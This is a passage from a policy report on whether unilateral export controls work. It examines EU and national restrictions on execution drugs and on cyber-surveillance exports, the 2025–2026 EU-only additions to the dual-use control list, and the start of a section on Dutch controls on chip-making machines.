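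This evidence concerns Italy and Britain more than the EU's own rule. Lundbeck restricted its sales about six months before the EU listed pentobarbital. Marris reported that Lundbeck's active ingredient and manufacturing were both in the United States. If so, there was no European export to license, but Carreau describes Lundbeck as exporting the drug to America. The listing probably mattered more for thiopental, which companies in Germany and Austria also produced. Both governments had warned their firms not to supply American executions, according to Amnesty International USA's *It is not, nor it cannot come to good*. The EU rule gave such warnings legal force.

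Manufacturers then went well beyond what the law required. The Commission's 2020 review cites one organisation's estimate that the EU list covered only 2 of the 14 drugs in American execution protocols. Any restrictions on the other 12 had to come from elsewhere, mainly from the manufacturers. Pfizer, an American company, was the last major manufacturer to adopt distribution controls, in 2016. Investors also pressed for controls. Mylan, another large manufacturer, lost USD 70 million of investment in 2014 when it couldn't guarantee that its products would not be used in executions.

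Litigation was delaying executions before the shortage. Lain quotes Richard Dieter, then head of the Death Penalty Information Center, as saying in 2008 that challenges to lethal injection had delayed more executions than appeals over race or innocence. The shortage gave defence lawyers more grounds for litigation, because each improvised change of drug created a new protocol to challenge. Carreau credits the EU listing largely to a year of lobbying by Reprieve, Amnesty International and other campaigners.

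Italy and Britain seem to have done the most to start the change, and the companies the most to extend it to nearly every drug. The EU regulation contributed less. It stopped other European exporters from reopening the trade and gave firms a legal reason to keep their distribution controls. The Commission says in its review that the effect on capital punishment abroad is hard to assess because so many other factors contribute.

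### Why a cheap drug was hard to replace

Each execution drug had only one maker for the American market. Thiopental is an old generic anaesthetic whose chemistry is publicly known, so in theory its market could have matched the competitive one in the earlier model, where other sellers replace nearly all lost supply. But 43 executions a year can't justify a new production line, and the publicity could damage the rest of a company's business. Hospira gave up a product worth less than 0.25% of its sales to avoid legal liability in Italy.

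American drug law further limited where states could buy execution drugs. In 2009 and 2010, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let several shipments of thiopental through to prisons without checking their quality. Federal drug agents later made several states hand over what they had bought from Dream Pharma, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *PharmaView*. When Texas and Arizona ordered from an Indian dealer despite an FDA warning, the authorities intercepted the drugs at the border. Foreign sellers existed, but the states could not lawfully buy from them. An army or an intelligence service buying abroad seldom has this problem, so the case is a poor guide to most export controls.

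The states still found substitutes. Switching drugs was the quickest option, and Oklahoma had probably used pentobarbital in three executions by late January 2011. When manufacturers cut off that supply too, states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and don't need the big manufacturers' finished products. At least half a dozen states got drugs by deceiving companies that refused to sell for executions. An Ohio official told staff to say they were calling from the Department of Mental Health.

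Some of the companies sued. In 2018 a Nevada court barred the state from using a drug made by Alvogen in a planned execution. The state's lawyer warned that the death penalty was "effectively dead" if companies could bring such suits, but other states continued executions. In January 2024 Alabama carried out the world's first execution by nitrogen gas, a method that does not depend on pharmaceutical companies. Texas and Tennessee were still using pentobarbital in 2026, fifteen years after Lundbeck and the EU restricted it.

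Executions in the United States nearly doubled in 2025. Davis Vanguard's *Surge in Death Penalty Cases Results in 47 Executions Across 11 States* (2026) lists the causes that SCOTUSblog identified, including federal support under President Trump, an increase in Florida, the resumption of executions in states such as Arizona, and the Supreme Court's refusal of every request for a delay. None of these concerns drug supply. Florida carried out 19 of the 47 executions in 2025, by Michigan Public's count (2025), and 20 of the 39 so far in 2026. States with the political will to carry out executions can evidently get what they need to do so.

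The substitutes are often worse, and an impure or unfamiliar drug can cause more pain to the prisoner whom the refusal to supply was meant to help. The pharmacy that supplied Missouri had 1,892 regulatory violations. Lain answers that lethal injection was never humane and that its visible failures have turned people against it. Public support for the death penalty did fall to 49%, its lowest level since 1971, in a Gallup poll taken after a failed execution in Tennessee in September 2026. But a control that works by making executions go wrong would be very hard to defend, and no European government has defended this one that way.

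It is harder to say how much more the states paid, because many have made their suppliers' identities secret. Lain reports that Idaho officials chartered a plane to another state and paid USD 15,000 in cash for drugs.

### What the firms lost

European firms seem to have lost very little. They could still export the drugs for medical use under licence, and the banned sales would have supplied only a few dozen executions a year. The Commission's review does not estimate lost sales, but only two of the 15 respondents to its public survey came from the private sector, which suggests that the control did not trouble exporters much. Mylan's experience suggests that selling drugs for executions could cost a company more than refusing to sell them.

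The control created some administrative work. Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medicine, described a "time-consuming preauthorization review for every shipment" in *Could obstacles to lethal injection lead to an end to the death* (Washington University in St. Louis). Companies with adequate controls now avoid this review through the global licences.

Patients arguably lost more than the exporters. Hospira's withdrawal took thiopental from American hospitals as well as prisons, while Lundbeck kept its drug available to people with epilepsy. Riley, in *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs*, writes that company restrictions also pushed patients seeking a legal assisted death towards unregulated and dangerous alternatives. The EU chose licences over a ban to avoid this kind of harm, but licensing could not stop a manufacturer from leaving the market.

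### Who followed

Britain restricted exports of these drugs first, and the EU followed within thirteen months. The British business secretary, Vince Cable, said he had always preferred action at EU level, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *European Commission Announces Tight Controls on Exportation of Lethal Injection Drugs*. Switzerland, North Macedonia and Montenegro later modelled their rules on the Anti-Torture Regulation, and Britain announced that it would keep the regulation's provisions after leaving the EU. All of these countries already opposed the death penalty, so the EU gave them a legal model more than it changed their positions.

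International efforts to restrict this trade have moved slowly. In 2017 the EU, Argentina and Mongolia launched the Alliance for Torture-Free Trade, whose members commit to restricting trade in goods for torture and execution. In June 2019 the UN General Assembly asked countries to examine whether common international standards were feasible. The UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, Alice Edwards, recommended a binding instrument in 2023, and more than thirty civil society organisations have called for a treaty. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025), which covers 2024, still describes the treaty only as a recommendation. It also describes plans to extend the EU's lists of torture equipment, but mentions no change to the list of execution drugs.

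## Surveillance technology: the EU's human-rights controls and the industry's objection

Makers of execution drugs mostly disliked having prisons as customers, but surveillance companies depend on police forces and intelligence agencies. When they are refused a licence, they lose a sale they wanted, and they have capable rivals outside Europe. If critics of unilateral controls are right, the evidence should be clearer in this trade than it was for execution drugs.

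### What the EU controls, and where the list came from

A telecommunications interception system captures calls, messages and subscriber data as they pass over a network. Intrusion software, or spyware, gets into a phone or computer without the owner noticing, and can copy its contents or switch on its microphone. A monitoring centre is the system officers use to store, search and analyse what they intercept. The trade in these tools is harder to regulate than the trade in gallows because police in democracies use them too.

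After the Arab Spring of 2011, researchers and journalists kept finding European products in the hands of governments that spied on their critics. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) recounts several cases, including Ethiopia's use of spyware from Gamma International and the Italian firm Hacking Team against journalists and opposition members living abroad. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software and internet surveillance systems to their control list. The EU then copied the entries into its own control list, Annex I.

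Entries on the Wassenaar control list bind governments only loosely. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) explain in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that each member decides on its own licences and none can veto another's sale. They also note that Israel, Brazil and China were still outside the arrangement in 2019. When the US Department of Commerce proposed rules to carry out the 2013 entries, the technology industry protested loudly, partly because security researchers use similar tools to find weaknesses in software.

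The other Wassenaar members agreed to list the same surveillance items, so the EU's controls on those items are not strictly unilateral. The argument over acting alone is about what the EU tried to add to these controls.

### The Commission's case for an EU-only list

Germany acted first, putting monitoring centres and data retention systems, which store records of people's communications, under national export control in 2015. In September 2016 the European Commission proposed to do the same for the whole EU through an "autonomous" list of surveillance items that Wassenaar did not cover. The proposal also included a catch-all control on unlisted items that a buyer might use to violate human rights, and a duty on exporters to investigate that risk.

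The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report on the EU Export Control Policy Review* (2016) gave the surveillance proposals a double plus for preventing human rights abuses and a minus for the global level playing field, because it was uncertain whether China or the United States would introduce similar controls. Makers of specialised intrusion and surveillance systems were few, small and "highly mobile", so they might relocate. European police forces also worried about this, since they buy from the same companies. The Commission still expected the economic damage to stay within one specialised industry with a small volume of trade.

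The Commission based the assessment largely on qualitative analysis and surveys. For the size of the whole cyber-surveillance industry, it had only an estimate from campaign groups of USD 5 billion a year. It had no figures for how many companies would move or how many orders they would lose.

In the public consultation, 61% of respondents to one question said a multilaterally agreed list was the best way to level the playing field across the EU, and 6% preferred an EU-only list. But about three-quarters of the 97 participants were exporters, manufacturers or industry associations. Civil society organisations, which made up 8%, tended to favour mandatory human rights criteria.

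The Commission's best economic argument was that a common control list would make it harder for firms in one member state to win sales that another member state had blocked, whatever Israel or China did. Two member states already had national controls on particular surveillance technologies, which put their own firms at a disadvantage and left buyers free to buy from another member state. In a survey covering all dual-use goods, about 14% of companies said that an authority had refused them a licence for a deal that an exporter in another member state then completed. The Commission also said that weak rules can hurt exporters. A French company was already facing a criminal case over alleged complicity in abuses in Libya, and in 2021 a Paris court indicted four executives of the surveillance firm Amesys for complicity in torture. They deny the charges.

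### What the industry and the member states objected to

DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, objected in its *Proposal for Recast of Export Control Regulation* (2018) that an EU list would work only if the Wassenaar members adopted it too. Otherwise, it argued, exports would continue from outside the EU, the abuses would go on, and European exporters would be at a disadvantage.

DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital technology industry in general, had a second complaint. The proposed wording was, in its view, so broad that it could cover a hammer, since a hammer "can be used" to violate human rights. A company that sends out millions of software updates a week has to screen its customers automatically, and a computer can't judge whether a foreign ministry is likely to abuse a product. The association therefore asked for a list of specific products, agreed at Wassenaar level, and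 an EU list of banned buyers. Narrower drafting could deal with most of this complaint, which would have been just as valid if every country had adopted the Commission's text. It is therefore not evidence that acting alone fails.

The European Parliament went some way towards this in January 2018, when 91% of members voted for amendments that limited the catch-all to surveillance items but kept the EU-only list. The Parliament titled its press release on the vote *Europe should not help dictators spy on their own citizens* (2018). Its Greens/EFA group describes a mechanism that would add an item to the EU list once a national authority had refused to allow its export, unless a qualified majority of the other member states objected.

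On 29 January 2018 eleven EU governments, including France, Germany and Spain, circulated a paper giving qualified support to an EU list. Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Ireland, Cyprus, the United Kingdom, Italy, Poland and the Czech Republic opposed it in a paper on 15 May, although the last three had also signed the January paper. According to WorldECR's *EU Member States push back on human rights-related tech export controls* (2018), the nine warned against "portraying Europe as a technology-averse continent". They wanted the EU to coordinate with the United States and other large economies so that it would not merely move the problem elsewhere.

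The split was less clear than the two papers suggest. *Surveillance exports*, an article by the German news site netzpolitik.org that draws on leaked Council documents, names Sweden and Finland as the firmest opponents, but also reports that Germany and France had earlier seen "no need" for the human-rights catch-all. According to Amnesty International's *Leak reveals states are ready to put human rights defenders at risk* (2018), opponents in the Council had defeated the catch-all by October 2018 and begun to oppose the list. The Council's negotiating position of June 2019 included neither the catch-all nor the list.

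According to SIPRI (2019), governments rejected the catch-all mainly for practical reasons. They feared legal duties that companies would struggle to interpret and authorities would struggle to enforce. SIPRI also saw a deeper disagreement over whether the EU should set higher standards than the rest of the world or only put into law what the regimes had agreed. It added that the EU could also restrict surveillance exports through sanctions, as it had already done for Iran, Myanmar, Syria and Venezuela.

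The three institutions reached a compromise in November 2020, and it became law in 2021. It left out the autonomous list but brought back a narrower catch-all as Article 5 of the Dual-Use Regulation. In a joint statement, a group of human rights organisations welcomed parts of the compromise but called it a missed opportunity overall (Amnesty International, *New EU Dual Use Regulation agreement ‘a missed opportunity’*, 2021).

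Meanwhile, some of the controls the Commission had wanted came through multilateral agreement. In 2019 SIPRI listed monitoring centres and digital forensics among the items Wassenaar did not cover. By October 2024 the Commission's guidelines treated monitoring software for police use and tools for extracting data from phones as listed items, and Human Rights Watch traces these categories to the Wassenaar list. Germany had controlled monitoring centres since 2015, so other countries may have followed its lead, although the sequence alone doesn't prove it.

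### How Article 5 works

Article 5 matters only when an item is missing from Annex I, because a listed item needs a licence anyway. An unlisted product passes through these steps:

1. The exporter checks whether the product's makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. If they did not, Article 5 does not apply.
2. The national authority may tell the exporter that the product is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter then needs a licence.
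3. If the authority says nothing but the exporter's own checks reveal such an intended use, the exporter must report it. The authority then decides whether to require a licence.
4. When an authority imposes a licence requirement, it informs the other member states and the Commission. The other states have to consider the information, but they don't have to impose the same requirement.
5. If all 27 member states notify the same requirement for essentially identical transactions, the Commission publishes it.

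The last step is what remains of the EU-only list. The Parliament's plan would have required a qualified majority to keep an item off the list, whereas under Article 5 one government can keep it off by doing nothing. This step was still untested in January 2024, and the only update to Annex I that year again followed the multilateral regimes.

The third step has a different weakness, since it depends on what the exporter knows. The Commission's October 2024 guidelines suggest warning signs, such as a customer's record of abuse, and mention unlisted products that may call for vigilance, including facial recognition and location trackers. But they do not oblige a company to look for these signs. A firm that investigates its customer may find that it must report its own sale, while a competitor that asks fewer questions does not. Germany's licensing office warns exporters that deliberately looking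 away may count as knowledge, and that "passivity does not protect". Human Rights Watch objects that reporting is not in a company's interest.

Even when an exporter applies for a licence, the destination country's poor human rights record does not automatically lead to a refusal. The EU's Common Position on arms exports requires governments to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk of internal repression, whereas Article 15 of the dual-use regulation requires them only to take that risk into account.

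### What the licensing offices decided

In 2024 member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, according to the European Commission. Of these, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems. Authorities granted 293 licences and refused 13. In 2023 they granted 330 and refused 20.

They therefore refused one application for about every 23 they granted in 2024, compared with one for every 16 or 17 the year before. Both refusal rates are higher than the 2024 rate for all dual-use licensing, which was about one refusal for every 38 individual licences. This suggests that officials examine surveillance exports more closely, though they still approve most applications. The decline from 20 to 13 refusals is too small to show that officials became more lenient, especially as the mix of buyers may have changed.

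The totals also don't show who the buyers were. A 4% refusal rate would be much more worrying if most applications concerned secret services in dictatorships than if they concerned the police in Norway. The Commission publishes destinations and item types separately, and gives approvals and refusals only as EU totals, so readers can't match products to countries or tell which applications succeeded.

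### What Human Rights Watch found

To try to fill this gap, Human Rights Watch sent freedom-of-information requests to the licensing authorities of all 27 member states between November 2024 and February 2026, asking for the data they had given the Commission. Seven provided it, eight replied that they had reported no such exports, and the other twelve refused, except for one that did not answer. Those twelve included the authorities of France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which Human Rights Watch counts among the largest exporters.

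The documents were mostly spreadsheets of totals and country codes, without company names, but some had enough detail to link a type of technology to a destination. Poland had received applications for only one type of item in 2023, interception systems, and had refused none, so its entry for Rwanda had to be for an interception system. Bulgaria supplied figures for authorisations instead of applications. In 2022 it had authorised exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan.

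Both destinations had a known record of spyware abuse. Human Rights Watch reports that Rwanda had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Researchers had also found substantial evidence that Azerbaijan was a Pegasus customer and had hacked journalists, activists and a UN worker in Armenia. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had examined the Rwandan sale and found no risk to human rights. Bulgaria's ministry said it had "zero tolerance for abuses" and declined to discuss Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy.

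Human Rights Watch chose these two cases because so much was already known about surveillance in both countries. They show that two EU governments granted licences after the new rules took effect, despite a well-documented history of abuse. Two cases cannot establish how often authorities approve such sales, and Human Rights Watch has not shown that either importing country's government used the European equipment against a particular victim.

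In June 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) published more detailed evidence from Bulgaria. Licensing records from 2018 to 2023 show that the government allowed one company, Circles, to sell surveillance technology to clients in 15 countries, among them Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. One product could intercept a target's phone calls remotely and locate both speakers. Another, a portable device, could capture data from nearby mobile phones. The clients included intelligence services, military and police bodies, and private companies.

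The records show that the exports were permitted but do not prove that they were delivered, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges. Some of the licences date from before September 2021, when the current regulation took effect, so not all of them are failures of the new rules. Bulgaria did not need Article 5 to refuse these sales, because interception systems and intrusion software were on the control list.

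Sweden illustrates a gap in the definitions. Its licensing authority reported no applications for cyber-surveillance items in 2023, although the Swedish company MSAB sells tools worldwide that bypass a phone's passcode and extract its messages, photos and location history. Trade data show exports to India every year from 2023. The Swedish authority explained that such tools may fall outside the controls because their makers did not specially design them for covert surveillance. An officer who has physical possession of a phone is not necessarily searching it covertly. Human Rights Watch calls this a loophole, though it found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had misused MSAB's products. The phrase "specially designed" addresses the industry's hammer example, but it also excludes some products that can do a great deal of harm.

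According to a Human Rights Watch (2026) press release, the Commission replied that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions. It also defended publishing items and destinations separately, arguing that so few companies sell this technology that detailed figures might reveal who they are. That worry has some basis. In May, Human Rights Watch named Circles as a Bulgarian exporter but stressed that nothing in the data linked it to Azerbaijan. Documents published in June then showed that Circles had a licence for Azerbaijan. But the regulation requires the annual report to cover applications by item, issuing state and destination, and Human Rights Watch argues that the legislators meant readers to see these together.

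The Commission's guidelines on the data also cite the risk, mentioned in the regulation's preamble, that other sellers would undercut a refusal. Secrecy may protect a refusal's effect, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the refusal had any.

### Where the companies went

The 2016 impact assessment predicted that surveillance firms could easily move abroad. Ten years later, many are still in the EU. Human Rights Watch reports that most member states have at least one surveillance company, and that most of the companies in a 2024 Google study of the spyware trade were based in the EU.

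Circles did move, but within the EU, from Cyprus to Bulgaria. Article 5 can't have been the reason, since the company was already receiving Bulgarian licences in 2018. Both countries apply the same EU control list, so the move could have eased the rules only if Bulgaria's licensing office was more lenient than Cyprus's. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but companies could still move for that reason as long as 27 national offices make the licensing decisions.

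Israel is the most important supplier outside the EU, and it has tightened its own rules. In November 2021, a few months after journalists revealed how widely governments had used Pegasus, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the list of countries to which companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The countries removed included Mexico, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. This weakens the assumption that Israeli companies will always take orders that Europe refuses, although the government can make exceptions or lengthen the list again.

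The same three countries appear among the destinations for which Bulgaria licensed Circles between 2018 and 2023. The published records don't show whether any of them turned to Bulgaria because of the Israeli cut. But Circles has belonged to the same corporate group as NSO, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, since 2014, and Bulgaria also licensed sales to NSO itself. A group with companies in both Israel and the EU may be able to offer a customer something from the EU when Israel refuses a licence. In that case, exports from Europe would undermine another country's control.

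Buyers could find some comparable products elsewhere. MSAB's main competitor is Cellebrite, an Israeli company, and a police force that could not buy one firm's phone-extraction tools would probably try the other's. Spyware and interception systems are less interchangeable. Pegasus takes over an individual phone, whereas an interception system captures traffic on a network, so Rwanda's access to Pegasus does not show that it could easily have replaced an interception system. Rwanda and Azerbaijan were both apparently Pegasus customers but still obtained European licences, which suggests that European products offered something extra, whether a different capability, a better price or a second supplier in case the first withdrew.

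### Defeated by foreign suppliers, or hardly applied?

If foreign suppliers had defeated the EU's controls, we would expect to find buyers who were refused a product in Europe and then bought a similar one elsewhere. The public record contains no such case. This is weak evidence, because the destinations of the 13 refusals in 2024 are secret and intelligence services don't advertise their purchases. But in the cases that have come to light, EU governments approved the exports, so Azerbaijan and Rwanda did not have to look for a seller outside the EU.

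The evidence therefore points much more to authorities applying the control lightly than to others defeating it. Governments granted more than nine in ten of the applications they decided. In the first two years of Article 5, they never used their joint power to set a common requirement.

The two readings imply different policies. If rivals would supply nearly everything Europe refuses to export, stricter licensing would mostly transfer orders to them, and the nine governments were right to put coordination first. The sensible course would then be to seek more Wassenaar entries and closer cooperation with Israel. If the controls have hardly been tried, their poor results are not evidence that refusals are useless. The fraction replaced, *r* in the earlier model, is unknown because Europe has withdrawn so little of its supply.

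Defenders of the controls also lack evidence that companies would tolerate strict rules. The companies have stayed in the EU, but most of them got the licences they asked for and had little reason to leave. The record doesn't confirm the losses the industry feared either. Thirteen refusals in a year can't have cost the sector much unless one of them was for an exceptionally large contract, though compliance costs and abandoned sales would add to the total.

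The argument from complicity does not depend on *r*, but it can justify only refusing a licence. A state that licenses the sale has supplied the tools itself, and cannot excuse this by saying that an Israeli or Chinese company might have supplied them instead.

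## The 2025 and 2026 additions to the EU control list

The Wassenaar Arrangement, from which the EU took its main surveillance entries, has struggled to add new entries since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to *A Tale of Two Systems* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2024), Russia reportedly vetoed new categories in 2023. Because the Arrangement works by consensus, a country that might want to buy an item could stop the sellers from restricting it together. Members still agree on small updates. They also kept discussing quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing, and SIPRI notes that national governments and the EU later controlled these technologies themselves.

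### National lists and the gaps between them

Spain adopted its national list in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June. Lithuania's measure, adopted on 28 June, was closer to a sanction. It banned exports of goods such as aircraft engines and machinery in order to weaken states waging war on Ukraine. Finland began consulting on a draft that November.

The European Commission's 2024 White Paper warned that exporters would get round such lists, and gave the example of a Spanish exporter who avoids a refusal by selling through another member state. If the product were a quantum computer, the exporter could sell it to a distributor in the other member state, who would then export it to the customer that Spain had turned down.

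The customer gets the machine a little later and pays the distributor's margin. The Spanish company still makes its sale, so the leak defeats the control but does the company little harm. The company loses the sale if a rival in the other member state makes a comparable machine and takes the order. This is displacement within the single market, and the fraction replaced, *r*, could be close to 1 even without a seller in China or the United States. The White Paper adds that fear of losing business may deter governments from adopting national controls.

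The White Paper's Spanish exporter is hypothetical, and the paper documents no real case. In the survey behind the Commission's 2016 proposal, some companies reported losing deals to exporters in other member states. This suggests that such cases occur, but the survey can't show how much quantum or chip-making equipment leaked.

A national list can also harm member states that had no say in it. A government can adopt one without consulting the others, but a foreign country may retaliate against the whole EU, and the Commission has to defend the list if another country challenges it at the World Trade Organization. In April 2025 the Commission recommended a non-binding procedure for coordinating new lists.

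### How the EU got around the veto

The White Paper described two ways to put the blocked items on the common list. The Parliament and the Council could pass an ordinary law, or the Commission could use a delegated act if member states confirmed they had made the necessary international commitments. The EU took the second route. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

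On 8 September the Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The Parliament and the Council had two months to object. The text then appeared in the Official Journal as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003 and entered into force on 15 November.

Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation allows the Commission to update the list to reflect commitments that states "have accepted as members" of the regimes. Previously, this meant copying entries that a regime had adopted, and Bromley and Brockmann could still write in May 2024 that the EU list was based exclusively on the regimes' lists. The Commission now also counts commitments that states make as Wassenaar members, even if the item is not on Wassenaar's own list. This reading fits the wording of Article 17 but seems a little strained, particularly for Cyprus, which was not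 a Wassenaar member according to the White Paper.

The new route probably still gives each EU government a veto, because the Commission relied on acceptance by all 27. But these governments can agree with each other more easily than with Russia, and the Commission has already used the Wassenaar commitments twice.

The second update went through the Council's working party on dual-use goods in January and April 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026). The Commission announced it on 14 September. The Brussels Times reported that day, in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine it. It took effect on 20 November, the day after its publication as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, according to *Check your material master* (2026),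 a guide from AEB, which sells export-control software.

The Commission's power to adopt these acts originally ran for five years from 9 September 2021. In July 2026 the Commission reported a "clear need" to extend it for another five.

### What is on the list now

Lawyers call the new EU-only entries the "500-series", after codes such as 3B501. Many of them depend on technical thresholds. The presentation *EU Export Controls regulatory updates* gives several examples from 2025, including an entry that covers cooling systems for quantum computers only if they can stay within a tenth of a degree of absolute zero for more than 48 hours while delivering at least 600 microwatts of cooling power.

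Another entry covers lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It includes every machine that uses light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. It includes machines at or above that wavelength only if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align successive layers to within 1.50 nanometres. The 2025 update also added quantum computers, advanced computing chips, high-temperature coatings, 3D printers and peptide synthesisers, which assemble the short chains of amino acids used in drugs and research.

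The 2026 update extended the chip-making entries to equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for inspecting the masks that hold a circuit pattern, and for cleaning single wafers. It also added more advanced chips, equipment for making silicon carbide fibres, technology for developing gas turbine compressors, and 3D printers for explosives, propellants and other "energetic materials". Both updates also include changes that the multilateral export control regimes agreed in the usual way. The Brussels Times lists Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group among the sources of the 2026 changes, so Russia did not block every proposal in those regimes.

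Some items seem to have moved from national lists to the EU list. According to Global Sanctions' summary, the July 2026 compilation of national lists included Spanish controls on 3D printing equipment for energetic materials and Finnish controls on high-performance chips. Four months later the EU list covered items of both kinds, though not necessarily with the same thresholds. The process is slow. Spain listed quantum computing almost two and a half years before the EU did, and any exports through member states without the control could continue in the meantime.

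For items on Annex I, the Spanish exporter can no longer avoid the licence requirement by selling through the distributor, who also needs a licence. The distributor's national authority must consult Spain before deciding, but it may still approve the sale.

### Unilateral action, or a coalition without Russia?

Several other large suppliers have comparable controls.

| Supplier | Comparable controls |
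|---|---|
| United Kingdom | National entries from 2024; its own 500-series from 16 December 2025; a second update due in force on 1 December 2026 |
| United States | Advanced chips and chip-making equipment from October 2022; quantum items later |
| Japan | Chip-making items, adopted in May 2023 |
| Canada | Quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, from 2024 |
| China | Outside Wassenaar; its own recent controls cover other goods, such as gallium, germanium and graphite |

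Britain's controls match the EU's most closely. Britain replaced its earlier entries to mirror the EU list, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). The British government linked its 2026 changes to "wider international commitments" in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). It laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* also describes a growing number of states adopting controls they had discussed at Wassenaar.

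These additions are mostly parallel measures by a coalition that could not get unanimity, so they are a misleading example of the EU acting alone. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025), from a Dutch industry body, cites the Financial Times as saying that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since the invasion. That fairly describes the legal procedure, but the EU was following the Americans, the Japanese and some of its own members, so the case is little evidence of whether others follow when Europe goes first.

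Pillsbury warns exporters that the coalition's controls are not identical. In October 2023 the United States widened its restrictions on selling lithography machines to certain Chinese buyers. The restrictions had covered machines that align layers to within 1.5 nanometres, and the new limit was 2.4. A machine with 2-nanometre alignment would fall under that American rule but not under the EU's 2025 entry. National licensing policies can differ even where the entries match. The United States has also become a less reliable partner. In March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, according to SIPRI.

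China took 25% of EU dual-use exports by value in 2024, counting both general and individual licences, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). For sales to China, *r* depends on whether the coalition holds and how quickly Chinese firms can make the equipment themselves. Chinese firms also compete with European ones for buyers in third countries, where they can offer whatever they already make.

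Even a unanimous Wassenaar decision would not have covered China, which is not a member. Russia, which blocked the decision, is not a leading seller of chip-making machines or quantum computers. Its veto therefore probably made little difference to what a refused buyer could get elsewhere, although it delayed the controls and forced the EU to find another legal route.

### How business and experts reacted

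Bora and Rueda (2025), writing for a Brussels research centre, report that businesses including the Dutch lithography company ASML were willing to accept EU-level reform, although the argument about lost sales suggests they would oppose it. ASML was already under Dutch controls, so a common list could cost it little and would bind competitors in other member states. The makers of execution drugs had a similar interest in a common rule. DIGITALEUROPE's members, by contrast, would have faced new restrictions under the EU-only surveillance list they fought in 2018.

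EU listing can make some exports easier. Pillsbury points out that firms may now be able to ship most of the new items to close partners under the general licence EU001, which does not cover items controlled only at national level.

Bora and Rueda also quote the French and German defence ministers as saying that the Commission "has no role to play" in export controls. But both countries had accepted the new commitments in May 2025, so they evidently objected to giving Brussels more power rather than to controlling these items. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the 2025 update "vital for the economic security of European companies".

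A briefing by the Parliament's research service was more reserved, concluding that the mixture of EU and national measures still left the Union without a "uniform, timely and effective" framework, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). SIPRI has broader concerns: controls adopted outside the regimes can weaken the technical review and exchange of information that the regimes provide, and China has signalled that it will retaliate against European measures. The EU entries avoid part of the first problem because Wassenaar members had already discussed many of the items and the entries apply to all destinations instead of singling out one country.

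### Unlisted goods are still a national matter

A machine that falls just short of a threshold needs no licence under Annex I, so only a catch-all or a national list can stop its export. The catch-alls also differ between member states. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), a Commission note from May, shows that 16 of the 27 require a licence if an exporter has grounds to suspect that an item is intended for one of the military or weapons uses in Article 4. Belgium, one of the 16, applies the rule only in Flanders and Wallonia. The 11 without this rule include Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland.

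An Austrian company that suspects its unlisted machine will end up in a foreign missile programme must therefore apply for a licence, while a German company must apply only if it knows of the use or the authority contacts it. For surveillance items, only ten states have the stricter rule, again counting Belgium. Several of the laws behind these rules are recent, including those of Croatia (2023), Ireland (2024) and Finland (2024), but some may have replaced older versions, so the dates don't prove that the rules are spreading.

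### Too early for data on effects

The White Paper proposed evaluating the Dual-Use Regulation in early 2025, but the Commission did not start until June 2026. The public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October, according to the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, and a separate consultation for companies and researchers closed on 11 September. The evaluation must cover security and the burden on trade. According to Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, it will also examine whether the rules have promoted innovation and international research collaboration.

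The evaluation is due between 2026 and 2028 and will have little data on the new entries. The latest EU licensing figures are for 2024, before either update. The 2025 figures will cover less than seven weeks of the first update. If the Commission keeps to its recent pace, it will publish data for 2026, the first full year, around the middle of 2028.

Even then, simply comparing exports before and after November 2025 would be misleading. Dutch chip-making equipment and Spanish quantum technology were already under national control, so their exporters may show almost no change. The effect of the EU listing should be clearest in member states that had no such controls, and in sales from Spain or the Netherlands to distributors in those states. The published licensing totals don't show either separately.

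## Dutch controls on chip-making machines

The Netherlands has kept the most advanced chip-making machines from China since 2019, long enough for the effects of its controls to show. These controls are also the closest European case to the chokepoint in the earlier model, because every maker of the most advanced chips depends on one Dutch company, ASML.

### What the machines do and who makes them

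A chipmaker prints a circuit pattern by coating a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film and using a lithography machine to project a shrunken image of the pattern onto it. Other equipment then etches the pattern into the wafer and deposits new material on top. A factory repeats this cycle dozens of times for one chip, and each layer must line up with those below it to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

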